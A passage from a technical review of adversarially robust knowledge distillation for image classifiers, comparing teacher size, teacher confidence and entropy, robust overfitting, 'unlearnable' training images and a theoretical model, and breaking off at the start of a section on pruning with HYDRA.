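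- Going from the ResNet-18 variant that Gowal's group published in 2021 to their WideResNet-28-10 lowered it by 4.7 points.

Students of the larger teacher did worse with all six methods in all three pairs. Gowal's group also published a WideResNet-70-16 trained on 100 million generated images, which Lee and Chung used as a teacher in their 2026 paper. Across the five methods the two papers share, students of the three networks averaged 46.9%, 42.0% and 40.7%, in order of increasing teacher size. Comparing scores between the papers seems safe because both also used the 57.71% teacher, and its students averaged 50.6% in each.

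This is the best evidence that larger teachers are worse for small students, and it supports the falling half of Zi and colleagues' curve. It also shows that the position of the peak varies. The best TRADES teacher was four times the student's size, but the best teacher from Gowal's group was hardly larger than the student.

However, these comparisons don't isolate size either. The larger network in each pair was also more robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched the amount of training data to each network's size. The first pair comes closest to isolating size, since its two networks have the same depth and nearly the same robustness, and it shows the smallest drop. A larger network also tends to fit its training images more closely and give more confident answers. The teacher's confidence could be what harms the student, and a small teacher can be just as confident. Lee and Chung favour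 an explanation of this kind.

### Damage late in training

Much of the difference between teachers appears only in the second half of training. Lee and Chung's students trained for 200 epochs, and their robustness usually peaked shortly after epoch 100. Between its peak and the end of training, accuracy under PGD fell by 0.20 points for the student of the 64.20% teacher and by 7.01 points for the student of the 63.38% teacher. The published AutoAttack scores appear to come from the final epoch. If AutoAttack accuracy fell by similar amounts, stopping training at each student's peak would reduce the difference between them from 9.9 points to about 3.

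The 2026 paper has enough detail for the same calculation on a single attack. The table shows results averaged over five distillation methods, for a good teacher and a bad one.

| Teacher | Student's peak PGD accuracy | Final PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20, 57.71% | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 66.10% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| Difference | 5.8 points | 12.5 points |

More than half of the final difference comes from robust overfitting, which early stopping can largely prevent. Averaging the student's weights over training also helps, but with the 63.38% teacher, the six methods in Lee and Chung's test then only matched, on average, the TRADES network trained without weight averaging or a teacher. The choice of teacher still matters with both fixes, but the effect is much smaller than in the headline scores.

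Overfitting can also pass from teacher to student. Lee and Chung trained one ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with standard adversarial training and saved it twice, at its most robust epoch and at the end. They used ARD to distill each copy into a new ResNet-18. The most robust copy largely prevented overfitting in its student, while the final copy made it worse. This teacher swap has the fewest confounds of all, because both teachers came from the same training run. Both were also the same size as the student, so a difference in capacity can't explain the result.

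### The capacity gap in ordinary distillation

Researchers had seen strong teachers produce weak students in ordinary distillation, where nobody attacks the images, before anyone studied the problem in robust networks. They usually call it the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger and more accurate image classifiers were often not better teachers, and attributed this to a mismatch in capacity. Stopping the teacher's training early made it a better teacher, much as it did in Lee and Chung's experiment with the two copies.

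Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, proposed adding an assistant network of intermediate size. The large teacher trains the assistant, which then trains the small student. Cho and Hariharan, however, had found that distilling in a sequence of steps was not an effective remedy.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) also found that a student language model can get worse as its teacher gets better. They attributed this to a gap in learning capacity, not to relative size alone. Learning capacity includes both the functions a network can represent and how well training can find them, so a student can have a capacity gap even if it has enough parameters.

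The pattern also holds for extremely small networks. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation for Resource-Constrained Applications*, Kaundanya, Cesar and colleagues (2026) distilled image classifiers small enough for microcontrollers. Distillation still helped when every teacher was far larger than its student, but accuracy improved more when the difference was smaller. They tested robustness to image corruptions and, in a driver-monitoring task, to a new set of drivers, but not to adversarial attacks, so their results can't show whether size matters for adversarial robustness.

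### Intermediate teachers and progressive shrinking

A robust version of the teacher-assistant method might distill the 73.71% WideResNet-94-16 into a WideResNet-34-10, and then distill that into a ResNet-18. Zi and colleagues and Lee and Chung didn't include such a chain in their teacher-swap experiments, which show only that replacing a very large teacher with a medium-sized one can help. A fair test of the chain would need a second WideResNet-34-10, trained without the large teacher, as a control, because any improvement might come simply from having a medium-sized teacher. The assistant could also learn the large teacher's faults and pass them to the ResNet-18.

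*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead shrinks the student in stages. It starts with one large network, trained with TRADES, that contains more than $10^{19}$ smaller networks sharing its weights. The large network teaches the smaller ones using RSLAD's loss. The first of three stages samples networks that differ only in width, the second also varies the depth, and the third also varies the number of channels inside each block. Afterwards, an engineer can pick a network that fits a particular device without retraining it.

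The gradual schedule matters within this scheme. When Mousavi and colleagues sampled networks of all shapes from the start, the most robust ResNet-type student was 14 points worse. The comparison with ordinary distillation is much less favourable to the scheme. The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD, with a WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher for RSLAD.

| Dataset | Network type | RSLAD | ProARD |
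|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3 | 50.5% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3 | 28.7% | 27.8% |

ProARD was ahead on CIFAR-10 and behind on CIFAR-100, and its networks had 6% to 25% more parameters in every row. Mousavi and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack scores. The method's main advantage is that it needs less computation. They estimate that producing networks for 50 different devices takes a sixtieth of the computation that separate RSLAD runs would need. The method is largely untested as a remedy for the capacity gap, because the teacher is only about the size of a ResNet-50 and the students in the ResNet rows are not much smaller.

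### Mismatched predictions

*Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the loss function. Most distillation methods use the KL divergence, which is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's exactly. Yin and colleagues argue that when the two networks' predictions are far apart, training the student to match exact values makes it fit the teacher's noise.

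Their method, SmaraAD, compares rankings instead, using the Spearman correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that the teacher and student give to class $i$, and $n$ is the number of classes, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the teacher rates a picture as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer, and the student rates it as 50%, 30% and 20%. Both rank the classes in the same order, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho$ is at its maximum of 1. The KL divergence is still 0.09, so minimizing it would make the student more confident. Ranks change in jumps and give no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation. SmaraAD also trains the student to base its decision on the same regions of the image as the teacher.

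Yin and colleagues tried five teachers with robust accuracy from 51.72% to 59.64%. They report that ResNet-18 students trained with KL-based methods became less robust as the teacher improved, while those trained with SmaraAD became more robust. Their main results compare two teachers in more detail, a WideResNet-28-10 with 55.34% robust accuracy and a WideResNet-34-10 with 59.87%. The last column below shows the effect of switching to the stronger teacher.

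| Student | Method | With the 55.34% teacher | With the 59.87% teacher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Average of five older methods | 49.4% | 49.2% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-18 | SmaraAD | 52.4% | 52.7% | +0.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | Average of five older methods | 47.8% | 46.8% | −1.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | SmaraAD | 51.9% | 52.2% | +0.3 |

For ResNet-18, the changes are too small to mean much without repeated runs, and one of the five older methods improved. For MobileNetV2, all five got worse. SmaraAD seems to stop the stronger teacher from doing harm, but the students gained only 0.3 points when the teacher gained 4.5. SmaraAD changes the loss and aligns the image regions at the same time, so the result doesn't show that exact matching was the whole problem. In a test that separated the two changes, the students were most robust with both.

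### Is the student too small?

Students of bad teachers do well on the training images, which they shouldn't if they were failing because they were too small to copy their teachers. In the 2026 paper by Lee and Chung, ResNet-18 students of the bad 66.10% teacher ended training with about 96% accuracy on attacked training images and 42% on attacked test images. Students of the 57.71% teacher reached only 83% on the training images but 55% on the test images. A ResNet-18 evidently has enough parameters to fit the bad teacher's targets on nearly all the training images, but what it learns in doing so doesn't carry over to new ones.

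A teacher the same size as the student can also fail. Students taught by the 55.54% ResNet-18 averaged about a point lower than students trained without a teacher, and five points lower than students taught by the WideResNet-34-20, which is 16 times as large as the ResNet-18.

Changing the distillation method can also recover much of the lost robustness without changing the student. With RSLAD, three of Lee and Chung's teachers, scoring 73.71%, 63.38% and 57.71%, produced ResNet-18 students whose scores differed by 10 points. With Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, the difference was 2.3 points, and the worst of the three students scored 50.34%. The students that scored low under RSLAD could therefore have learned more from their teachers. Part of the recovery comes from reduced overfitting, because SAAD includes weight averaging.

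So a difference in size is neither necessary nor sufficient for distillation to fail. But the student's capacity could affect how much harm a bad teacher does. If so, MobileNetV2 should suffer more than ResNet-18, which has five times as many parameters. Yin and colleagues' results fit this prediction, but Lee and Chung's are mixed. Averaged over six methods, their ResNet-18 students fell 3.3 points below TRADES with the 73.71% teacher, and their MobileNetV2 students fell 4.4 points below. With the 63.38% teacher, the gaps were 4.6 and 4.3 points, so the smaller student lost slightly less.

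Making the task easier gives better evidence that capacity matters. Lee and Chung repeated the distillation with several limits on the attack, using four teachers and a ResNet-18 student. The table gives the student's robust accuracy.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy at 8/255 | Student at 2/255 | Student at 4/255 | Student at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 80.18% | 72.03% | 55.47% |
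| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 81.42% | 71.13% | 53.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 79.89% | 66.70% | 44.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 79.46% | 65.47% | 41.85% |

At 8/255 the best and worst students are 13.6 points apart, but at 2/255 they are only 2.0 points apart, and the best one has a teacher 24 times its size. The student has the same number of parameters throughout, so the difference in size between teacher and student can't explain why the gap narrows as the attack weakens. The gap narrows because the student can learn to classify more of the training images robustly. With the weakest attack it can learn nearly all of them, so even the worst teacher does little harm.

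## Which training images a small student cannot learn robustly

With perturbations limited to the usual 8/255, a ResNet-18 student still fails on thousands of CIFAR-10's training images when its test accuracy peaks. The teacher's predictions on those images seem to determine whether the student gets worse afterwards. The evidence comes mainly from two papers by Lee and Chung. In 2025, they argued that teachers fail when they are too confident about images altered to fool the student. In 2026, they argued that this confidence is harmful on a particular set of images, which small networks can't learn robustly.

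### Confident teachers and unstable students

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy of a teacher's prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with ten classes it can't exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A prediction of 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% deer has an entropy of 0.80. Lee and Chung altered training images to fool ResNet-18 students and then gave the altered images to the teachers. Teachers whose students did poorly had much lower entropy on these images than teachers whose students did well.

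To study why confidence might do harm, they split the student's expected loss under attack into bias and variance. Imagine training many students with the same teacher on different samples of images, then attacking each of them on the same test image. Let $\hat y$ be one student's probabilities for its attacked version of the image, and let $\bar y$ be the geometric mean of these probabilities over all the students, rescaled to add up to 1. If $y$ is the true label, then

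$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar y)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{adversarial variance}}$$

A third term, for uncertainty in the label itself, is zero when each image has a single label. Bias is high when the students are wrong on average, and variance is high when their answers depend heavily on which images they trained on. Lee and Chung estimated the variance by training one student on each half of CIFAR-10, and repeated this with a second random split. The table shows their results with RSLAD for four teachers. The last column gives the share of training images that pass a test of transfer between student and teacher, explained below.

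| Teacher | Adversarial variance | Fall in PGD accuracy after the peak | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 56.94% | 0.0059 | 0.15 points | 98% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 64.20% | 0.0267 | 0.20 points | 68% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 73.71% | 0.0834 | 5.44 points | 20% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 63.38% | 0.3058 | 7.01 points | 15% |

Splitting the data into more parts raised all four variances, because each student then had fewer images, but it never changed their order.

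Part of the link between confidence and variance is built into the measure. Suppose one student rates an attacked image as 60% cat and 40% dog, and another gives the reverse. Their variance is 0.02. If the split is 90% and 10% instead, the students still disagree about the label, but their variance is 0.32, which is 16 times as high. A student that copies a confident teacher would therefore have a higher variance even if retraining changed no more of its labels. The fall in accuracy doesn't have this problem, since accuracy counts only whether the label is right.

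A label-mixing experiment gives better evidence that confidence itself is harmful. Lee and Chung took the 64.20% teacher, which works well, and trained students on the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,T(x) + \alpha\,y$$

for increasing values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the target for the cat picture changes from 70%, 20% and 10% to 85%, 10% and 5%. Dog is still twice as likely as deer, so the target keeps the teacher's view of the wrong classes and only becomes more confident. The student's variance rose steadily with $\alpha$, and students with higher variance overfitted more. This shows that a good teacher becomes worse when its answers become more confident. Whether a bad teacher would become good if its answers were softened is a separate matter, which mixing in labels can't test.

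### Attacks that fool only the student

Confidence on attacked images suggests that the attack isn't affecting the teacher much. Lee and Chung checked this for each image by running two attacks, a change $\delta_S$ designed to fool the student and a change $\delta_T$ designed to fool the teacher. They call the student's adversarial example transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

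An example passes this test if the teacher's output on the image perturbed to fool the student is at least as close to its output on the image perturbed to fool the teacher as to its output on the clean image. When an example fails, the teacher's output on the student's perturbed image is almost the same as on the clean image, and if the teacher is confident, that output is nearly a one-hot label.

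The share of transferable examples predicts the outcome of distillation well. Across the 15 published teachers in Lee and Chung's 2026 comparison, its correlation with the students' average AutoAttack accuracy is 0.94, far stronger than the correlation for the teacher's own robust accuracy. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher. Changing the distillation method raised it from 20% to 33% with the same 73.71% teacher. Training the student against stronger attacks also raised it in a similar experiment with the 63.38% teacher. A low share could therefore be partly a result of poor training, and Lee and Chung themselves describe it as a symptom. Nobody can calculate the share before a student has been trained.

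They also tested how useful the transferable images are. A ResNet-18 trained for 90 epochs on all 50,000 images with the 73.71% teacher. At that point only 4,839 images were transferable, and training continued on different subsets:

- With all the images, the student finished at 44.42% AutoAttack accuracy.
- With only the 4,839 transferable images, it finished at 44.00%.
- With only the other 45,161 images, it finished at 43.05%.

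Training on a tenth of the data made the student about as robust as training on all of it, because the 0.4-point difference is close to the variation between runs. The remaining images still improved the student's accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 80.70% with only the transferable part to 84.28% with all the data.

### Weighting images by the teacher's entropy

SAAD, the method in the 2025 paper, keeps all the images but gives more weight to those on which the teacher is uncertain. If $\ell_i$ is the distillation loss for image $i$, SAAD minimizes

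$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\;\ell_i$$

An image gets very little weight if the teacher still classifies it with near certainty after the attack on the student. Entropy is a proxy for the transferability test, which needs a separate attack on the teacher and so takes a lot of computation when the teacher is large.

Lee and Chung give a mathematical reason for the substitution. An image's transfer score is the left side of the test minus the right side, so the image passes if its score is at least zero. Lee and Chung prove that the score is at least $H(T(x+\delta_S)) + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability that the teacher gives any class under its own attack. They warn that this bound can be uninformative if $m$ is tiny. In fact, it can prove that an image passes only if the teacher gives every class the same probability under both attacks. With $C$ classes,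 the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound is at most zero, and it equals zero only in that case.

The case for using entropy is therefore empirical. Given one transferable and one non-transferable image, the teacher has higher entropy on the transferable one about 77% of the time. The entropy must be measured on the attacked image, since weighting by the teacher's entropy on clean images lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Teachers are also rarely wrong when they are uncertain. On the fifth of attacked training images where two confident teachers were least sure, both still chose the correct class more than 94% of the time.

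With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD reduced the student's variance from 0.0834 to 0.0385 and its overfitting from 5.44 points to 0.93, compared with plain RSLAD. SAAD also adds other components, such as weight averaging, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to entropy weighting. In a separate experiment with the 63.38% teacher, RSLAD's student scored 42.22% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adding only entropy weighting to RSLAD raised this to 50.46%, and adding only weight averaging raised it to 48.16%. Both reduce overfitting, so their benefits probably overlap.

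### Finding the robustly unlearnable set

SAAD's weights come from the teacher, but for the 2026 paper, Lee and Chung looked for images that are hard to learn robustly regardless of the teacher. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods had no teacher (standard adversarial training and TRADES), and the other four were ARD with four different teachers. They saved each network at its peak robust test accuracy, before serious overfitting, and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. An image belongs to the robustly unlearnable set if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and to the learnable set if all 60 classified it correctly.

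| Network | Unlearnable: all 60 wrong | Learnable: all 60 right | Always wrong, standard adversarial training | Always wrong, ARD with the 56.94% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

MobileNetV2's unlearnable set is almost six times the size of WideResNet-34-10's. Lee and Chung conclude that small networks can't represent the robust features these images require. As further evidence, they started from random noise and adjusted it until a ResNet-18 produced the same internal features for it as for an attacked image. The result was a recognizable object for learnable images, but mostly noise or a distorted shape for unlearnable ones.

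The rest of the table makes the role of capacity less clear. WideResNet-34-10 has the smallest learnable set despite its size. Its failures seem to vary more from run to run, which also makes it less likely that all 60 networks fail on the same image. The last column hardly depends on size. With the 56.94% teacher, WideResNet-34-10 consistently failed on 9,682 images, although it can learn most of them from ordinary labels. That teacher's predictions on hard images are very uncertain, so its students gain little from fitting those images. A network can therefore fail on a training image because of its own limits or because its targets are too uncertain.

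With standard adversarial training, a ResNet-18 can eventually fit even its "unlearnable" images, classifying nearly all of them correctly under attack. To test what it learns from them, Lee and Chung shuffled these images' labels and trained the network again. It still fitted almost all of them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy dropped severely. So for a ResNet-18 trained this way, the correct labels of about 5,000 images apparently help robust test accuracy no more than random labels do.

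Larger networks may also fit these images by memorizing them. They tend to fit training images faster, so they could have memorized more of these images by the time their test accuracy peaks. The unlearnable set would then shrink as networks grow, even if the larger networks had found no better features.

Bad labels are another possible cause. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled. A ResNet-18 trained on the 10,000 easiest images didn't overfit, while one trained on the 10,000 hardest overfit severely. When a network was trained on the full dataset, its test accuracy began to fall as it started to fit the hardest groups.

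These results, from a different group five years earlier, support the idea that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues also found that an image's difficulty, which they measured as a rank, hardly depends on the architecture. This is compatible with an unlearnable set that shrinks as networks grow, because a larger network can learn more of the hard images without changing their order.

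Wrong labels probably account for only a small part of the set, since the labels stay the same while the size of the set changes greatly with the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, it contains 38 images at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. This isn't conclusive, because a wrong label is also easier to memorize under a weaker attack.

Unlearnable images also appear in other datasets. On CIFAR-100, Lee and Chung found 14,727 such images for MobileNetV2 and 6,867 for ResNet-18. For WideResNet-34-10 they print the same totals as for CIFAR-10, which is probably a copying error. On Tiny-ImageNet, 30 networks of a ResNet-18 variant all failed on 25,391 of the 100,000 training images.

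### A student with one missing feature

To explain how these images could damage a student, Lee and Chung analysed a model simple enough for proofs. Each image consists of several patches, and each patch is a list of $d$ numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One patch carries the signal, which is $\alpha y\mathbf{u}$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y\mathbf{v}$ in an unlearnable one, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. The student is a two-layer network with filters $\mathbf{w}_r$, and its output simplifies to

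$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle \mathbf{w}_r, \mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

where $p$ runs over the patches. A positive output means a prediction of $+1$. The filters must stay perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so the student can't respond to the signal in an unlearnable image. This constraint stands in for limited capacity.

Both teachers in the model are confident and correct on learnable images. On unlearnable ones, the cautious teacher gives each label a probability of one half, while the confident teacher, which can detect $\mathbf{v}$, gives the correct label a probability close to 1. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct label and $z$ the student's output times $y$, which is positive when the student is right. The slope of the distillation loss is

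$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - q, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start, $z$ is close to 0 and $\sigma(z)$ is close to one half. On an unlearnable image, the cautious teacher's slope is then also close to 0, so the student barely changes. The confident teacher's slope is about $-\tfrac12$, which keeps pushing $z$ up. Because the student doesn't respond to the signal patch, it can raise $z$ only by aligning its filters with that image's random noise, and so it memorizes the noise.

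The student memorizes noise late in training because every learnable image strengthens the shared direction $\mathbf{u}$, while each noise pattern appears in only one of the $N$ images. Ignoring constants and logarithms, memorizing the noise takes $N(\alpha/\sigma_n\sqrt d)^3$ times as long as learning $\mathbf{u}$. This matches real training, where robust accuracy first rises and then falls.

Memorized noise makes the student vulnerable on new images. A filter that has memorized a noise pattern has small weights on almost all $d$ coordinates. An attacker who changes every coordinate by $\epsilon$ can shift that filter's response by about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma_n$, which is large because the theorems assume $\epsilon$ is well above $\sigma_n$. The real signal lies along a single coordinate, so the attacker can only weaken it from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\epsilon$. The student has still learned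 $\mathbf{u}$, but the shift in its response to noise can outweigh that signal.

Lee and Chung proved two theorems, one for standard adversarial training and one for distillation. Each describes two opposite outcomes, which hold with high probability:

| Training | Student's response to noise | Robust error on new learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learnable images only | Stays near its starting level | Tends to 0 |
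| Standard, a few unlearnable images | Memorizes at least one image's noise | At least about 1/2 |
| Distillation, cautious teacher | Stays near its starting level | Tends to 0 |
| Distillation, confident teacher | Memorizes at least one image's noise | At least about 1/2 |

The two distillation rows assume that the training set includes a few unlearnable images. The guarantee for the cautious teacher holds only for a limited training time, but that time is longer than the confident teacher's student takes to memorize the noise.

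### How far the theory fits real networks

The theorems assume conditions that CIFAR-10 doesn't come close to meeting. The dimension $d$ must be larger than about $N^2$, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The number of unlearnable images can't exceed roughly $\log d$, or about 8, but ResNet-18 has 5,217 of them. The robust error also excludes new images that carry $\mathbf{v}$, on which the student fails.

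These conditions may be stricter than necessary. Lee and Chung simulated the model with $d = 100$ and $N = 200$, far outside the range the theorems cover, and saw the same behaviour. As the share of unlearnable images grew, the cautious teacher's students stayed robust. Students with no teacher or with the confident teacher still reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but their test accuracy fell sharply.

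A more serious simplification is that attacks during training may change only the signal patch, while the attacks that later defeat the finished student may change any part of the image. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in such a favourable setting must come from the teacher's targets. But real adversarial training attacks the whole image, so it should at least partly discourage a student from relying on noise that an attacker can exploit.

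They also tested the prediction on real images. Starting with ResNet-18's learnable set, they replaced up to 20% of the images with unlearnable ones, then trained new ResNet-18s. Robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, both with standard adversarial training and with the confident 63.38% teacher. With the cautious 56.94% teacher, it remained stable even at 20%, and the student never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, presumably because it failed to fit many of the unlearnable ones. Together with the shuffled-label results, this is good evidence that fitting these images causes overfitting, but it doesn't show that a missing feature is why the student can't learn them.

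The theory also doesn't explain all of the harm. It predicts that students of both teachers learn the useful feature equally well and differ only once memorization begins. But students of a confident 66.10% teacher peaked almost six points below those of a cautious 57.71% teacher, so much of the difference existed before accuracy began to fall. Memorization may start before the peak, or the confident teacher may be worse in some other way.

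### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If confidence on unlearnable images does the damage, a designer could check for it before distilling anything. Training 60 networks to find the images would be expensive, so Lee and Chung use a shortcut:

1. Train one network of the student's architecture with standard adversarial training, and save it at its peak.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong under attack.
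3. Attack these images using that network, give the results to each candidate teacher, and choose the teacher with the highest average entropy.

Across 19 published teachers, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The result was similar when the reference network was trained with TRADES.

Lee and Chung then trained students from two of these teachers, using five distillation methods with each. On the unlearnable images, the 66.10% teacher had an average entropy of 0.059, meaning its predictions were almost completely certain, and the 57.71% teacher had 1.882. Students of the low-entropy teacher averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack, and students of the high-entropy teacher averaged 50.59%. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, since even the worst method with the high-entropy teacher scored 48.66%, nearly five points more than the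 best method with the low-entropy one.

High entropy is useful only if the teacher is also accurate. A network that gave every class 10% for every image would have the highest possible entropy, but a student would learn nothing from it. In the theory, the cautious teacher is uncertain only on unlearnable images and confident on all the others. Published robust networks all classify CIFAR-10 well, so the problem doesn't arise among the 19, but it could arise if someone simply softened a teacher's outputs to improve its score.

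It is also unclear how much the unlearnable set adds to the prediction. Lee and Chung compare their criterion with the teacher's clean accuracy and robust accuracy, both of which are poor predictors. A teacher that is confident about hard images is usually confident in general, so its average entropy on all attacked training images might work nearly as well, and computing it would not require finding the unlearnable images.

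No independent group appears to have repeated the search for unlearnable images or the test of the entropy criterion. The closest recent work is *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). They re-ran four of the same distillation methods with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that scores 54.33%, and their ResNet-18 students reached 50.01% to 52.02%. This agrees with the finding that a teacher of modest robustness can work well, but they used only one teacher and didn't measure its entropy.

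Their own method is less consistent with the advice to prefer uncertain teachers. For each image, it looks for a second altered version to use alongside the student's adversarial example. On this second version, the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class as on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on both versions. Training on the second version alone gave 51.84%, training on the student's adversarial example alone gave 51.83%, and using both gave 52.46%. More confident targets therefore did no harm in this case. The teacher may be uncertain enough about hard images that the increase in confidence doesn't matter.

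### The student's limits and what a cautious teacher leaves

Lee and Chung's two papers make compatible claims about capacity. In 2025, they argued that the main obstacle is the failure of attacks to transfer, and that a capacity gap can't fully explain why teachers fail. Their argument was against using the teacher's size as a predictor, and size remains a poor predictor. In 2026, they studied how the teacher behaves on images that are too hard for the student, and attributed the problem to features that the student is too limited to represent. They had already suggested this explanation at the end of the 2025 paper, as a topic for future work.

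A teacher can harm a student even when it has no more capacity than the student. An overfitted ResNet-18 teacher made a ResNet-18 student overfit too, presumably because the teacher had become confident about hard images by memorizing them. This kind of overfitting requires only a confident teacher and images that the student can't yet classify by any rule that works on new images.

More data might provide such a rule without a larger network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which allows a proof that no attack within a given distance succeeds. After 3,000 epochs, one of them was provably robust on almost every CIFAR-10 training image against changes of Euclidean size 1, but it did much worse on test images. The paper concludes that capacity isn't the bottleneck with this amount of data, but that larger networks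 would probably help if the dataset grew by several orders of magnitude.

A cautious teacher mainly prevents overfitting. Lee and Chung measured how much preventing it could help a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. They compared the network's results on each test image at its peak and at the end of standard adversarial training. The network resisted the attack at both points on 34.4% of the images, only at the peak on 10.2%, only at the end on 3.3%, and at neither on 52.1%. Keeping the 10.2% that it lost would have raised its final accuracy under attack to only 47.9%. Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of those lost images correctly, so it had lost its resistance to the attack rather than its ability to recognize the objects.

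The cautious teacher's students had about 83% robust accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. Of the 45 points of error on the test images, about 17 match the error on the training images, and the other 28 come from failing to generalize. Limited capacity could explain the 17 points but is a less natural explanation for the 28. Even the 17 may not be due to capacity alone, because these students' training targets put little pressure on them to fit hard images.

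*Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that bias accounted for most of the error in adversarially trained networks. Extra width reduced only the variance, and early stopping reduced the variance but slightly increased the bias. Unlabelled data and pre-training did reduce the bias, which suggests that they might help a small student. The paper measured squared error on unaltered test images, so the result may not carry over exactly to accuracy under attack. Still, it would explain why stabilizing a student leaves its accuracy under attack close to 50%, while a ResNet-18 variant trained on 100 million generated images reached 58.50% without a teacher.

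Repeating the search for unlearnable images with ResNet-18s trained on that many generated images would help show whether capacity or data limited the original students. If most of the 5,217 images became learnable, and the networks also did better on new images, the original students mainly lacked examples. If most remained unlearnable, ResNet-18 itself would be the more likely cause.

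## Pruning experiments: removing weights from a robust network

Unlike distillation, pruning keeps some of the robust network's own weights. On CIFAR-10, the best method can delete 99% of a ResNet-18's weights and lose only about four points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. However, the networks in these experiments start out much less robust than the best distillation teachers.

### Why robust accuracy suffers more

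The simplest way to prune is to delete the weights closest to zero and fine-tune the rest. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, tried this on VGG16, an image classifier with 15.3 million parameters. With 99% of its weights removed, the normally trained network kept 91% of its clean accuracy (95.1% to 86.1%). The adversarially trained network kept 76% of its clean accuracy (82.7% to 63.2%) and only 66% of its robust accuracy under PGD (51.9% to 34.1%).

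The same thing happens when a network is sparse before training begins. Sehwag and colleagues trained a much smaller VGG network with 75% of its weights missing. With normal training, it reached 92% of the full network's clean accuracy, but with adversarial training it reached only 74% of the full network's robust accuracy. The difference was smaller in larger networks.

One likely reason is that the correct class has a smaller lead over the runner-up on attacked images. Suppose its lead is 3.0 on a clean image and 0.4 after an attack. If pruning reduces both leads by 0.5, the network still classifies the clean image correctly but misclassifies the attacked one.

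Robust networks also seem to have fewer weights to spare. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found fewer near-zero weights in VGG-16 after adversarial training than after normal training. However, a weight's size is a crude measure of its importance, because a weight of 0.01 that multiplies an activation of 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 that multiplies an activation of 1.

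### HYDRA: choosing weights by the robust loss

HYDRA chooses which weights to keep by their effect on the loss under attack. If $\theta$ is the list of trained weights and $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, the problem is

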